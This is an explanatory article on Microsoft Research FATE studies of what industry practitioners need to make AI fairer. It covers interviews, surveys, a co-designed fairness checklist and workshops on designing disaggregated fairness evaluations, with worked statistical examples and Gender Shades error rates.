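# Microsoft Research FATE studies of what industry practitioners need to make AI fairer

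## Before 2019: fairness research and the teams that build AI products

AI systems often work better for some groups of people than for others. A speech recognizer may misunderstand speakers of one dialect more often than speakers of another, and an image search for a profession may return mostly pictures of men. Researchers call it a fairness-related harm when an AI system treats, serves or depicts some groups worse than others. Research on such harms grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, but researchers knew little about how product teams at technology companies handled fairness from day to day, even though those teams were best placed to change the products.

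From 2018 onward, researchers in and around the FATE group at Microsoft Research asked practitioners what they needed to make AI fairer. They counted as a practitioner anyone on a team that builds products or services using AI, including product managers and designers as well as engineers. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267. In 2022, Michael Madaio and colleagues published a study of how practitioners design fairness evaluations.

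### The FATE group

FATE stands for Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics in AI. The group is part of Microsoft Research's New York City laboratory, and its public page, *FATE* (2017), dates from March 2017. Its members study the social consequences of AI and draw on fields outside machine learning, including human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computer systems), sociology, anthropology, media studies, political science and law. Their methods reflect this range and include interviews and workshops, which are common in several of those fields but unusual in machine learning.

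FATE was still active in May 2026, when Microsoft Research listed eight members, including Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Miro Dudík, Hanna Wallach and Jenn Wortman Vaughan. According to Microsoft Research's *STAC* page, Wallach founded a sister team in 2022, the Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which concentrates on measuring the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems and works closely with FATE.

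A FATE study is usually the work of a changing mix of Microsoft employees and academics. Kenneth Holstein, of Carnegie Mellon University, began the 2019 study as a summer intern at Microsoft Research, and his co-author Hal Daumé III had a second affiliation at the University of Maryland. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the Gender Shades study discussed below, was a postdoc in the group, according to the MIT Club of Northern California's *Timnit Gebru* profile. Microsoft Research's *FATE* page was still advertising for interns and postdocs to start in summer 2026. Microsoft still has a stake in the subject because it sells AI products of the kind these researchers examine.

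### Two kinds of harm

Much of the early work on fairness was about decisions that affect people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. A system causes an allocative harm when it unfairly withholds opportunities, resources or information from a group. For example, a hiring tool might recommend men over equally qualified women.

Many other AI systems caption photographs, translate sentences or rank search results, and these can damage a group's standing. A system causes a representational harm when it stereotypes, demeans or fails to recognize a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of an image search for "doctor" that returns more pictures of men than of women. The harm lies in what viewers come to believe about who becomes a doctor, since the search itself doesn't refuse anyone a job.

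The distinction was fairly new when the Microsoft researchers began their interviews. Abbasi and Friedler (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, credit Crawford with proposing the study of harms of representation in a talk at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. The distinction matters in practice because the two harms require different measurements. An auditor can count how many applicants from each group a lender approves, but measuring stereotyping first requires deciding which depictions count as stereotypes, and reasonable people will disagree about some of them.

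### What fairness research offered by 2018

Holstein and colleagues write that fairness researchers had mostly developed statistical definitions of fairness and algorithms for detecting and reducing departures from them.

A statistical definition of fairness sets a numerical condition that decisions must meet. One requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from every group. Another requires it to reject creditworthy applicants at the same rate in every group. Conditions that each sound reasonable can be impossible to meet together, as Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

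Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A go on to reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A tool that predicts reoffending flags 50 people in group A, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in group B, 16 of them correctly. In both groups, 80% of its flags are correct and it misses 20% of those who reoffend. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended, or 20%, against 4 of 80 in group B, or 5%. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the tool wrongly flags some people, no adjustment can make all three percentages equal across the groups. Someone has to decide which of them matters most, and that decision can't be derived mathematically.

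Some algorithms altered the training data, some added a fairness constraint during training, and others corrected a finished model. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) belongs to the last group. It corrected a classifier that guessed gender from photographs of faces. The classifier was 94.4% accurate overall, but it was wrong about 23.1% of the women and 0.7% of the men. The correction method could query the classifier but not see inside it, and it had no additional demographic information. It still brought error rates to about the level that retraining achieved, or better.

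Most of this work took the dataset as fixed. That suits academic research, where competing methods need the same data for a fair comparison, but a company can often collect more. Irene Chen and colleagues objected to this habit in 2018, arguing that where unfairness comes from having too few examples of a group, the remedy is to collect data rather than constrain the model, as *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) recounts. The reason is that a constraint can even out the errors by making the model worse for the group it served well, while new data may help the group it served badly.

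The methods also typically assumed that the developer knew the race, sex or other sensitive attribute of each person in the data. By 2018 developers were bundling these methods into fairness toolkits, software that computes fairness metrics and offers ways to reduce the disparities it finds. Holstein and colleagues judged that the available algorithms often shaped the initial design of these tools more than the needs of product teams did.

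### Measuring each group separately

Developers usually test an AI system by running it on a test dataset and reporting its average performance, which makes disparities between groups difficult to find. A disaggregated evaluation instead measures performance separately for each group.

In another invented example, a company tests a speech recognizer on 1,000 audio clips, 900 from speakers in group A and 100 from speakers in group B. The recognizer fails on 45 of the clips from group A (5%) and 23 of those from group B (23%). Altogether it fails on 68 clips, or 6.8%. A manager who sees only that figure will think the product works well for nearly everyone, though it fails more than four times as often for group B as for group A.

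The average also depends on who is in the test set. If the company had used equal numbers of clips from both groups, the average for the same recognizer would have been 14%. The failure rate for group B is also hard to estimate precisely from only 100 clips. By the usual rough calculation, the true rate could be anywhere between about 15% and 31%. The gap is real in this example, but its size is uncertain until the company records more speakers from group B.

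The practice of evaluating results separately for each demographic group began outside AI. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to report clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Researchers had also compared face-recognition performance across demographic groups before 2018, but the Gender Shades study made the practice famous.

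In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classified a face as male or female. Existing test photographs were mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels, using a standard six-point scale. The April and May 2017 versions of the products made the following errors.

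| Error rate (%) | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Splitting the results only by sex or only by skin type would have understated the problem. Microsoft's product had an error rate of 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, both far below its rate for darker-skinned women.

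The European portraits were sharper than the African ones. To check whether this explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were about as sharp as the European ones and whose parliament had the widest range of skin types. Every error that Microsoft's product made there was on a darker-skinned woman. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though this does not prove that skin color itself was the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledged that darker skin might go together with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

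These figures are no longer current. Microsoft released a new version in response, according to *Saving Face* (2020). *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reported a retest on the same portraits, which found Microsoft's and Amazon's products generally more accurate than those in the original study, with a similar pattern between groups. Gender Shades showed companies that outsiders could find a serious disparity in a product already on sale. But Buolamwini and Gebru had access only to the products' outputs, so they could not tell why the product teams had missed the disparity or what would have helped them find it.

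### The first interviews, in the public sector

Answering such questions requires talking to the people who do the work. Holstein and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had done so, and it came from outside Microsoft and concerned governments. In *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns reported on interviews, held in late 2016, with 27 people who built, managed or bought machine-learning systems for public bodies in five OECD countries. The systems dealt with matters such as tax fraud, policing, prisons and child protection. To protect the interviewees, the researchers did not name the countries, but they said that the United States was not among them.

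The interviews were close to what researchers call semi-structured. In a semi-structured interview the researcher brings a list of topics but lets the conversation follow what the interviewee brings up. Veale and colleagues asked people to describe their role and their project, steered them toward fairness and accountability where needed, and often asked whether anything surprising had happened. They found some participants through documents and news databases and others by snowball sampling, in which contacts and participants pass the invitation on to people they know. They then analyzed their notes by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages and gathering related labels into broader themes. (Public bodies commonly forbid recording, so the quotations rest on notes that the interviewer typed up the same day.)

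The interviewees were well aware of fairness problems. Several kept protected characteristics such as ethnicity out of their models, and one tax agency also left out age and location, although the law allowed both. A modeller in a justice ministry excluded race even though it was predictive. He explained that his data recorded convictions rather than offenses, so a model trained on it could learn which groups the courts convict more readily.

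Their difficulties, however, were rarely the ones that fairness algorithms addressed. After a tip-off led investigators to look for human trafficking at car washes, one police department's model began to predict trafficking at car washes and little else. Another force sent officers where its model predicted crime, crime moved in response, and the model's accuracy collapsed within four weeks. Fairness methods mostly assumed that the population behind the data stays the same, but in these cases the police's own actions had changed the data. Performance was also hard to explain. A model of road collisions appeared to be almost 100% accurate because collisions are rare, but only one in five of its warnings was right.

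Staff dealt with such problems mainly through people and routines. Intelligence officers, for instance, corrected crime maps by hand, using local knowledge that the model lacked. None of the interviewees could show mathematically that these habits made the systems fairer, and the habits could disappear when a key employee left. Veale and colleagues concluded that fairness tools designed without regard to such conditions were likely to fail. They based this on a mismatch between what the tools assumed and what the staff described, and did not test any tool with the interviewees.

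The 27 interviews can also show that a problem occurs, but not how common it is across governments. If one modeller describes a feedback loop in detail, then barring error or invention such loops occur, and researchers who design fairness methods have reason to take them into account. But the number of interviewees who mention a problem is not a reliable guide to how common it is. The researchers did not choose participants at random, and people who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than those who decline. If one practitioner in five cares strongly, and those who care are four times as likely to accept an invitation, half of the people interviewed will care strongly, and interviewing twice as many will not correct the figure. In a loosely guided conversation, a person may also have a problem and never mention it. Veale and colleagues said that they wanted a wide range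 of experiences and chose not to aim for a representative sample.

There were good reasons to doubt that findings from the public sector would hold in companies. Holstein and colleagues observed that public-sector staff were often used to thinking about fairness but new to machine learning, while industry practitioners tended to be the reverse. A tax official works under constitutional and administrative law and may have to defend a decision before a tribunal. The developer of a chatbot or an image captioner has no such body of rules to start from, and it may be much less clear what fair behavior would be. Companies also have different motives and priorities from public agencies. Their products reach further because public bodies often build their own systems on machine-learning services that companies sell.

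## 2018–2019: interviews with 35 practitioners and a survey of 267

The first systematic study of fairness work in companies grew out of a software project. Wallach and her colleagues had written code that trains a classifier to satisfy a chosen fairness metric, and they were considering an interface for it. They talked to product groups at Microsoft and to people at other companies, Wallach said on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*. Classification tasks, such as granting or refusing a loan, were less common in industry than they had expected from the research literature, and they began to wonder whether fairness research matched what product teams needed. Four of the five researchers came from machine learning and had little experience of interview studies, while Holstein, the intern, came from human-computer interaction.

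### How the study worked

Holstein and colleagues began with half-hour interviews of six product managers. All six worked at one large technology company, according to the slides of a 2019 conference tutorial by Holstein, Wallach and colleagues, *Challenges of incorporating algorithmic 'fairness' into practice*. The interviewers left "fairness" undefined to hear what the managers took it to mean. If a manager could not recall a fairness problem, the interviewer asked whether there might be undetected ones, or whether anything else had surprised the team. Some managers then realized they had relevant experiences.

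The main round consisted of 29 longer interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The two rounds together covered 25 product teams at 10 companies. Coverage was uneven, since six of the 35 interviewees worked on a team that built essay-scoring software and three on a team that built an image captioner. Many of the most detailed cases come from those two teams.

The interviews covered product development from data collection to fixing problems. At each stage, the interviewers asked for a real episode and how the team had handled it. They then asked the interviewee to imagine returning to that moment with a magical oracle that could answer any question. The oracle was meant to keep people from requesting only what they thought was possible. A manager of a translation product wanted it to produce a hundred more examples of a reported failure, to convince colleagues that the problem was serious. The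 interviewers also asked how the team currently tried to answer each question the interviewee had for the oracle.

The researchers coded about 25 hours of recordings by affinity diagramming, which builds themes up from individual statements instead of fixing them in advance.

The researchers based the questions and most of the answer options in an anonymous online survey on those themes. They emailed the survey to contacts at more than 40 companies and advertised it on social media and in online forums. A total of 287 people started it, and the researchers analyzed responses from the 267 who completed at least one section beyond the background questions. Respondents could add comments, but a survey built this way is better for checking how many people share a known need than for finding needs the interviews missed.

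### Recruiting people who feared exposure

Holstein and colleagues recruited interviewees by writing to members of teams whose products the press had criticized for unfairness, and to contacts at more than 30 companies. They asked everyone to pass the invitation on. Many people were eager to take part, but contacts often declined. Some feared that the press would learn their company's name, and some worried about revealing trade secrets. Others distrusted researchers because they had seen them benefit from criticizing products in public without helping to improve them.

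One interviewee wanted more researchers to work inside product groups instead of "sitting outside of the problem and critiquing it". Holstein and colleagues quoted this in their slides but added that outside criticism can have a great effect, citing Gender Shades as an example.

The researchers promised not to link any finding to a person, team or company, to destroy the recordings after transcription, and to let interviewees review quotations before publication. These promises made candid interviews possible, but they also limit the evidence. Readers cannot tell how many of the problems occurred at Microsoft, and the quotations include only what interviewees were willing to see in print.

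### Changing the data before the model

Many interviewees said their teams looked first to the training data, which most fairness algorithms did not change. Wallach said on TWIML AI that product teams start with the data because they often control what they collect or select, while the model may be part of a much larger system and hard to change.

An engineer on the essay-scoring team described a typical problem. To score African American students fairly, the model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students, but the team's data contained very few. The team paid people to score essays, so it couldn't simply score every available essay to find more. An algorithm that adjusts the model would not have supplied the missing essays either. The engineer wanted guidance on which schools to collect them from.

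The team also doubted the scores. Its human scorers followed a detailed rubric, but a designer on the team suspected that irrelevant factors influenced them, and a model trained on biased scores will learn the bias. The engineer proposed testing the scorers with a tool, hypothetical at the time, that would rewrite an essay in another group's vernacular without changing its content. The team would slip both versions into the scorers' pile, and a difference in scores would show that the scorers were reacting to the dialect.

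Teams that collected more data rarely knew how much they needed. The product manager of the image captioner called the process "hope and trial and error", and a developer on the same team said estimates were often wrong and an answer could take two weeks. A developer on a different captioning team described collecting new data as a last resort because of its cost.

More data also helps only if someone knows what is missing. Customers complained that the first team's captioner recognized celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. The developer might notice that the dataset had too few pictures of a Taiwanese celebrity, but could not choose new ones without knowing the person's face. "But, Beyoncé, I know what she looks like," the developer said. Holstein and colleagues thought hiring more diverse teams might help, but that no single team was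 likely to know enough about every culture where a global product is used. They suggested that teams and companies share test sets and case studies with each other.

The groups that matter also vary with the product. A technical director said that people tend to think of ethnicity and gender first, but that for software that evaluates writing, the important difference might be between native and non-native speakers.

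### Finding problems before customers do

Interviewees said their teams looked for security risks in advance but usually investigated fairness only after a complaint. One software engineer expected to learn of a problem when "someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that, despite user studies, their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment.

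Small user studies are one reason. A researcher who worked on chatbots tested them with eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random sample of ten will include nobody from that group about 60% of the time.

A disaggregated evaluation can cover far more cases, but it requires knowing which group each person belongs to. Many interviewees had this demographic information only for whole regions or organizations, or not at all. In the United States, for example, student-privacy law and school policies typically prevent companies from collecting it about individual students. One interviewee noted that figures for a whole school are a poor substitute, because the product might be used only by the gifted or the remedial students.

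One team working on automated hiring lacked data on people's sex and ethnicity, so it built a tool, the "SETHtimator", to estimate them from names and IP addresses, which give a rough location. The team found the tool buggy and decided not to use it.

Such guesses can hide the disparity the team is looking for. In the invented speech-recognition example above, the recognizer failed on 5% of the 900 clips from group A and 23% of the 100 clips from group B. Suppose the company guessed the group wrong for 20% of the speakers in each, regardless of how well the recognizer understood them. It would then assign 260 clips to group B, of which 180 really came from group A. The measured failure rates would be about 10.5% for group B and 5.5% for group A, reducing the apparent gap from 18 percentage points to 5.

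*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) drew on interviews with 38 people in or near fairness work and found that practitioners often still lacked the demographic data they felt they needed, although the law required some of them to collect it.

### Repairing a whole product

A team that finds a problem must still decide what a fair result would be. One web-search team knew that an image search for "CEO" returned mostly white men and experimented with ways to change the results. In user studies, many people objected because they regarded image search as an objective representation of society and thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" the results. The product manager still saw a strong argument for showing a wider range of images. The team could learn from user studies what searchers would accept, but not whether the original results did harm by reinforcing a stereotype.

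A page of images has no single correct answer, so an error rate could not settle this dispute. Holstein and colleagues heard similar concerns from people who worked on chatbots and tutoring software, where the effect on a user depends on a long series of interactions. These interviewees wanted to evaluate the whole product. One suggested simulating many conversations before launch to find risky patterns. Another compared educational software to a medical treatment, whose effects on different groups need to be studied in the real world.

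Fixes could also have side effects. One developer said that after changes to data or models, the metrics might improve while some users found the product worse for their purposes. Several teams therefore preferred small local fixes, such as blocking a particular output. One interviewee quoted in Holstein and colleagues' tutorial slides describes the aim as fixing the case under investigation while trying "not to break anything else". But local fixes sometimes caused new unfairness, for instance when the blocking harmed certain groups of users.

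The image-captioning team's model often labeled female doctors as nurses. A carefully designed test set exposed the error, and the team traced it to imbalances in the training data. The team found a fix without having to correct the model: it replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" in the captions with "healthcare professional". The new captions no longer repeated the stereotype, but they were less informative about both doctors and nurses. A fairness toolkit that only measures and adjusts a model would not have led the team to this solution.

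### What the survey percentages count

Most interviewees said that their organizations did not generally reward work on fairness, and they often did it on their own time. The survey pointed the same way. Only 21% of respondents said that their team prioritized fairness "a lot" or "a great deal", and 36% said "not at all". (Studies from 2020 onward examined the incentives behind such answers more closely.)

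Other figures are easier to misread because respondents saw many questions only if their earlier answers made them relevant. For example, Holstein and colleagues report that 73% had collected more training data to address a fairness problem. This is 73% of the 21% whose teams had tried to address one, so it represents about 41 of 56 people, or 15% of the whole sample. The table converts several percentages into approximate numbers of people.

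| Survey answer | Published percentage | People asked | People who gave this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team considers fairness when collecting or curating data | 58% | 174 | 101 |
| The team has found potential fairness issues in its products | 49% | 168 | 82 |
| The team has fairness metrics (rated very or extremely accurate) | 23% | 69 | 16 |
| The team runs automated fairness tests (rated very or extremely accurate) | 20% | 69 | 14 |
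| The team collected more training data to address an issue | 73% | 56 | 41 |

About 86 survey respondents said their team had found no fairness issues. Of these, 80% suspected there might be some, and 55% thought undetected issues probably or definitely existed.

Results from the smallest groups are the least certain. With 56 respondents, chance alone could shift a result near 50% by about 13 percentage points in either direction, even if the researchers had drawn the sample at random. Holstein and colleagues attribute some results about repairs simply to "survey respondents", such as the finding that 40% had tried designs meant to limit the worst possible harm. Only people whose teams had detected a problem saw that part of the survey, so these percentages are based on at most about 82 people.

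The paper reports that 65% of respondents were on teams with some control over data "collection and curation", but later gives a figure of 25% for control over "data collection processes". Tutorial slides by Holstein and colleagues describe the 65% figure as control over "collection or curation". The most likely explanation is that many teams could select or clean existing data, but far fewer could decide what to collect. If so, better guidance on collecting data would directly help only about a quarter of the respondents' teams, while tools for examining existing datasets could help many more.

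The survey also asked people to rate possible forms of support, from "not at all" to "extremely" useful. For 14 of these, Holstein and colleagues report the share of respondents who chose "very" or "extremely". The lowest was 52%, for tools to help model developers communicate with data collectors. The highest was 71%, for tools to predict how a fairness repair might affect users' experience. Eleven of the 14 fell between 60% and 71%, and different numbers of people rated each one. The results therefore give only a weak indication of what to build first.

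The survey's usefulness ratings are even weaker evidence of whether practitioners would use the tools. A respondent can call a hypothetical tool very useful without committing to use it. A team that gives fairness no priority may sincerely want such a tool but never find time to learn it. A better test would be to offer several teams working tools and record which tools they were still using months later.

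### Whom the findings describe

Holstein and colleagues warned that they might have interviewed unusually motivated people. They had deliberately approached teams that had received bad publicity, and many interviewees had put considerable effort into fairness, sometimes without support from their leaders. The researchers therefore argued that the findings should be read as obstacles practitioners meet even when they want to make a product fairer.

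The argument is convincing for obstacles that have little to do with motivation. If a committed team cannot obtain demographic data about schoolchildren, a less committed team won't obtain it either. The argument is less helpful for deciding which obstacles matter most across the industry. A team that has never tried to measure unfairness hasn't discovered that its data are inadequate, and its obstacle may be a lack of interest or a manager who won't allow the time.

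The survey spread through personal contacts and open advertisements, so it probably has a similar bias. The 49% of respondents who had found issues may well be higher than the industry figure. The bias in the answers about priorities could go either way, because motivated respondents may work on teams that care more than most but may also judge their teams more harshly.

Some people did not take part in the interviews because they feared exposure, and some of them may have known of worse problems than the participants did. The interviews also covered only major companies. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) examined startups, public service organizations and companies outside the technology sector. Few had invested in tools to explain their models' behavior, which suggests that smaller organizations might also struggle to build the fairness tools that the interviewees wanted.

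## 2020–2022: a fairness checklist and the design of fairness evaluations

Practitioners in the 2019 study often worked on fairness in their own time and without a set procedure. In two later studies, Michael Madaio and colleagues gave practitioners a procedure and recorded their responses. The first study's procedure was a checklist covering the whole life of a product, and the second's was a method for designing disaggregated evaluations. Madaio worked on the checklist as a summer intern from Carnegie Mellon University and had joined Microsoft Research by the second study.

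### A checklist without pass marks

By 2019 a survey had counted 84 sets of published principles for ethical AI. Principles are too abstract for engineers to act on, so some organizations turned theirs into checklists. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, observed that few of these organizations seemed to have involved practitioners, and that most items were yes-or-no questions. People in other fields had learned to be wary of such checklists. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, or ran several together, and missed critical steps, while surgeons at first refused to use their checklists.

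The researchers therefore designed a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, including 15 product managers and 13 data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The researchers asked practitioners in 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes how they handled fairness problems and what they would want from a checklist. Meanwhile, two of the researchers and others at Microsoft wrote a draft. In eight workshops, participants attached notes suggesting changes and put colored dots on items they thought would be especially easy or hard. The researchers revised the draft and held 19 more workshops, where participants also reacted to storyboards of teams using the checklist well or badly.

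The finished checklist covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea to changes after launch. A team begins by listing the people its system may affect and considering whether the system should exist. The team then looks for possible harms and either revises its plans or writes down why it can't and considers stopping. Later it defines its own fairness criteria and decides how far the product may depart from them. The checklist doesn't set a minimum score for the product.

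Madaio and colleagues left out thresholds because they doubted that fairness could be reduced to a set of agreed technical steps. They thought structural engineers' checklists were a better model for AI than pilots' checklists. A pilot's checklist is mostly a reminder of known steps, while structural engineers use theirs to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks, many of which nobody can list in advance. Participants also distrusted thresholds. One product manager warned that teams could easily game any item about whether they had met a certain number.

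### Lone advocates and the pace of release

Participants described fairness work as the project of a few committed individuals. People often discovered problems by chance, for instance because two colleagues sat near each other. No stage of development required anyone to raise a concern, so anyone who did seemed to be holding up the work. One participant felt like "this annoying squeaky wheel". Others wanted to push harder but feared for their careers. A designer recalled a panel where senior staff told a room of junior designers to do the ethical thing and not worry about their careers, which the designer thought was easy for senior people to say.

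Companies rewarded speed. "I get paid to go fast," said a software engineer, whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule.

Many participants thought a checklist would help by making it part of the job to raise concerns. One product manager said that when time runs short, teams first drop whatever isn't an official process. Another recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but now held such products back.

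The same formality also worried some participants. One suspected that highly procedural processes produce a procedural understanding of fairness. Another had seen people complete a security checklist and wrongly conclude that they were safe.

Some product managers wanted companies to include fairness in the metrics they use to judge teams. One imagined a quarterly list for a vice president that rated each manager green, yellow or red. Such ratings require something to count, and teams can game a count of completed checklist items. A checklist meant to start discussions is harder to game, but it gives a vice president little basis for rating managers.

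Participants commented on drafts of the checklist and imagined using them, but the researchers did not test whether it made products fairer and left trials with teams for later. A 2024 study followed practitioners who adapted the checklist to their own work. The closest evidence comes from surgery, where nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns after hospitals introduced checklists. It is uncertain whether the same would happen in a product team, whose risks are less familiar.

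Participants expected it to be especially hard to monitor fairness after launch and to consult the people a system affects. Teams already tracked revenue and speed after launch, but not fairness. Most thought they lacked the resources or methods to consult a wide range of people.

### Five decisions

The checklist leaves each team to work out how to measure fairness. Barocas and colleagues divided this task into choices about why, when and how to conduct a disaggregated evaluation, and who should do it. Outside evaluators are more credible because they have less reason to report favorable results. But they may not know how the system works internally, and they can often test it only after release, when it may already have harmed people.

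Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, asked product teams to design fairness evaluations of their own systems. The study involved 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. A manager from each team first gave a 30- to 60-minute interview. Seven teams then completed two 90-minute workshops with a researcher, held two to six weeks apart. The other three declined to continue after the interview. All sessions took place by video because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

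Each team had five decisions to make:

1. What does good performance mean for the system, and which metrics capture it?
2. Which uses and settings should the evaluation cover?
3. Which direct stakeholders and demographic groups are most likely to experience poor performance?
4. What data does the evaluation need?
5. How will the team judge from the results whether the system is fair?

A direct stakeholder is anyone who uses or operates a system, or who is directly affected by someone else's use of it. If a company uses software that blocks a money transfer, the sender is a direct stakeholder, even though the software's maker may regard only the company as its customer.

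The last decision is difficult because equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real-world disparities, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. But most of the difficulties that Madaio and colleagues reported came earlier, with metrics, groups and data.

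The researchers encouraged the teams to keep working on the design between the two workshops. No team had discussed it by the second workshop, although some had other fairness work under way.

### Metrics, groups and data

Most of the teams had no standard metric, such as the share of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong. A text-prediction team usually judged its features by how often people accepted a suggestion, but a difference in acceptance between groups does not necessarily mean that either group is worse off. The team invented metrics for the quality of the system's output and for how catastrophic its failures were. Several teams created new metrics but could not agree on whether to use them.

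On a team that built fraud-detection software, the choice of metric nearly caused "a literal fight". The fraud specialists wanted the model to be as strict as possible, while the business side did not want it to flag almost every client. The team eventually got the two sides to compromise, but only on overall performance. When the workshop turned to fairness, the team could not choose a metric without consulting both sides again. The people whose transfers the software might wrongly flag had taken no part in the earlier talks. The team's technical manager said the customer defines the best metric, and by "customer" he meant the companies running the money-transfer platforms.

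The choice of metric determines which disparities an evaluation can detect. Suppose fraud-detection software misses the same share of fraud in every group but wrongly blocks one group's honest transfers three times as often as another's. An evaluation that measures only missed fraud would find no disparity.

Participants wanted experts and people who had experienced the harms themselves to help them choose groups. Their teams usually consulted only customers and users, and many did so only to get feedback on the product. Participants therefore suggested relying on the experience of people on the team, though one product manager recognized that the team might then miss harms that customers were experiencing. Rapid expansion added to the difficulty. A member of a text-summarization team said that "the gas pedal is to the metal" and that the company was entering many markets and languages at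 once.

Privacy rules restricted the collection of demographic data. A member of one team, which built software to identify skills in resumes, said the team had no approved way to collect the data it needed. Three teams had used data from their colleagues or were considering it, but one participant pointed out that such data would come only from "people who type like us, talk like us". Recruiting employees from minority groups would not fully solve this problem. Someone who speaks African-American English at home may write differently in work email, so equal performance for Black and white employees would be weak evidence of how well the product serves other Black users.

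### How teams ranked the groups

Every team identified more direct stakeholders than one evaluation could cover. Demographic groups also multiply quickly when combined, since five factors (such as age and gender) with three groups each produce 243 combinations. The researchers therefore asked the teams which groups they would prioritize. This question caused the most debate in the workshops, and participants proposed four grounds for ranking the groups.

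Several participants wanted to start with the most severe harms. They had no direct measure of severity, so they would have to estimate it, often without asking the people affected. One applied scientist suggested multiplying the harm by the share of users in the group, which favors large groups. Suppose 200,000 users experience a harm that the team scores at 2 out of 10, and 10,000 users experience one that it scores at 10. The totals are 400,000 and 100,000, so the team would address the milder harm first, although each person in the smaller group suffers five times as much. Another participant raised this problem in a workshop but had no solution.

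Teams also considered how easily they could collect data or fix a disparity. This sometimes favored groups that are poorly served. The resume team, for example, gave top priority to people who dictate their resumes because it was already working with an accessibility group. But a product manager on the text-prediction team cited British English as a problem the team could fix quickly. Madaio and colleagues noted that its speakers were unlikely to get especially poor results, and that neither AI systems nor society typically marginalizes them.

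Practitioners also considered publicity when setting priorities. A colleague on the same team asked how much bad publicity poor performance for British English would cause, and guessed that African-American English ranked higher on both publicity and severity. Of the three grounds, only ease favored British English. Publicity is an unreliable guide to need, however, because it favors people who can attract attention on social media and draws teams toward failures that have already made headlines.

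Finally, participants expected their companies to favor valuable customers and markets. Almost every team described a system in which a company ranks countries or languages in tiers by business opportunity, launches in tier 1, and expands to tiers 2 and 3 later. The text-prediction team often started with English in the United States and Canada. Participants said launches followed commercial opportunity and did not seem to depend on fairness evaluations, though in principle a team could use the delay to learn from one market before entering the next. One product manager added that if the product makes people more productive, speakers of a tier 3 language who get it two years late fall further behind. If evaluations follow the same tiers, the company will also investigate those speakers' problems last.

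### Evidence, funding and company-wide guidance

Teams needed money to collect and label data for an evaluation. To get it, they had to show their leaders that the system was causing harm, but they needed the evaluation to produce that evidence. Several teams complained about this circular problem. A member of the resume team wanted case studies in which a team had measured a disparity and then fixed it.

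Outside researchers can break the circle because they don't need the company's budget to gather evidence, as Gender Shades demonstrated. The circle may also help explain why teams gave weight to publicity, since a scandal at a competitor gives them evidence they don't have to pay for.

Participants wanted more guidance from their companies. One asked for a company-wide list of demographic groups that every team would have to consider and then rank for its own product. Another suggested a central store of test datasets. Madaio and colleagues thought some participants might have wanted to avoid responsibility for ranking the groups themselves.

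They also doubted that central guidance would serve marginalized groups. Participants acknowledged that products and their uses differ. A group that is marginalized in one country may also not be in another. Above all, the company would write it under the same commercial pressures that shaped the teams' decisions, so the guidance might favor valuable customers and top-tier markets.

These are good reasons to distrust a company's choice of groups, but weaker reasons to have no list. Without a list, a team can overlook a group without noticing, whereas a team that has to consider the group must at least decide to leave it out. Groups missing from the list are at greater risk of being overlooked, because teams may assume that nobody needs to think about them. Madaio and colleagues wanted companies to consult direct stakeholders and experts before entering new markets, which could help companies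 find the missing groups.

### Company researchers studying company staff

Six of the seven teams that completed the workshops built language technology, so problems with dialects and translation may be less important for other kinds of technology. Three members of the text-prediction team supplied many of the quotations, including the whole discussion of British and African-American English, and other teams may reason differently. The researchers watched teams plan evaluations rather than carry them out.

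Participation was voluntary, and the researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness. Participants may also have exaggerated their efforts because fairness is a socially desirable topic, a risk that *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) acknowledges in its own interviews. Both effects would make fairness work look more advanced than it usually is. Companies that require evaluations may differ, and Madaio and colleagues recommended studying them.

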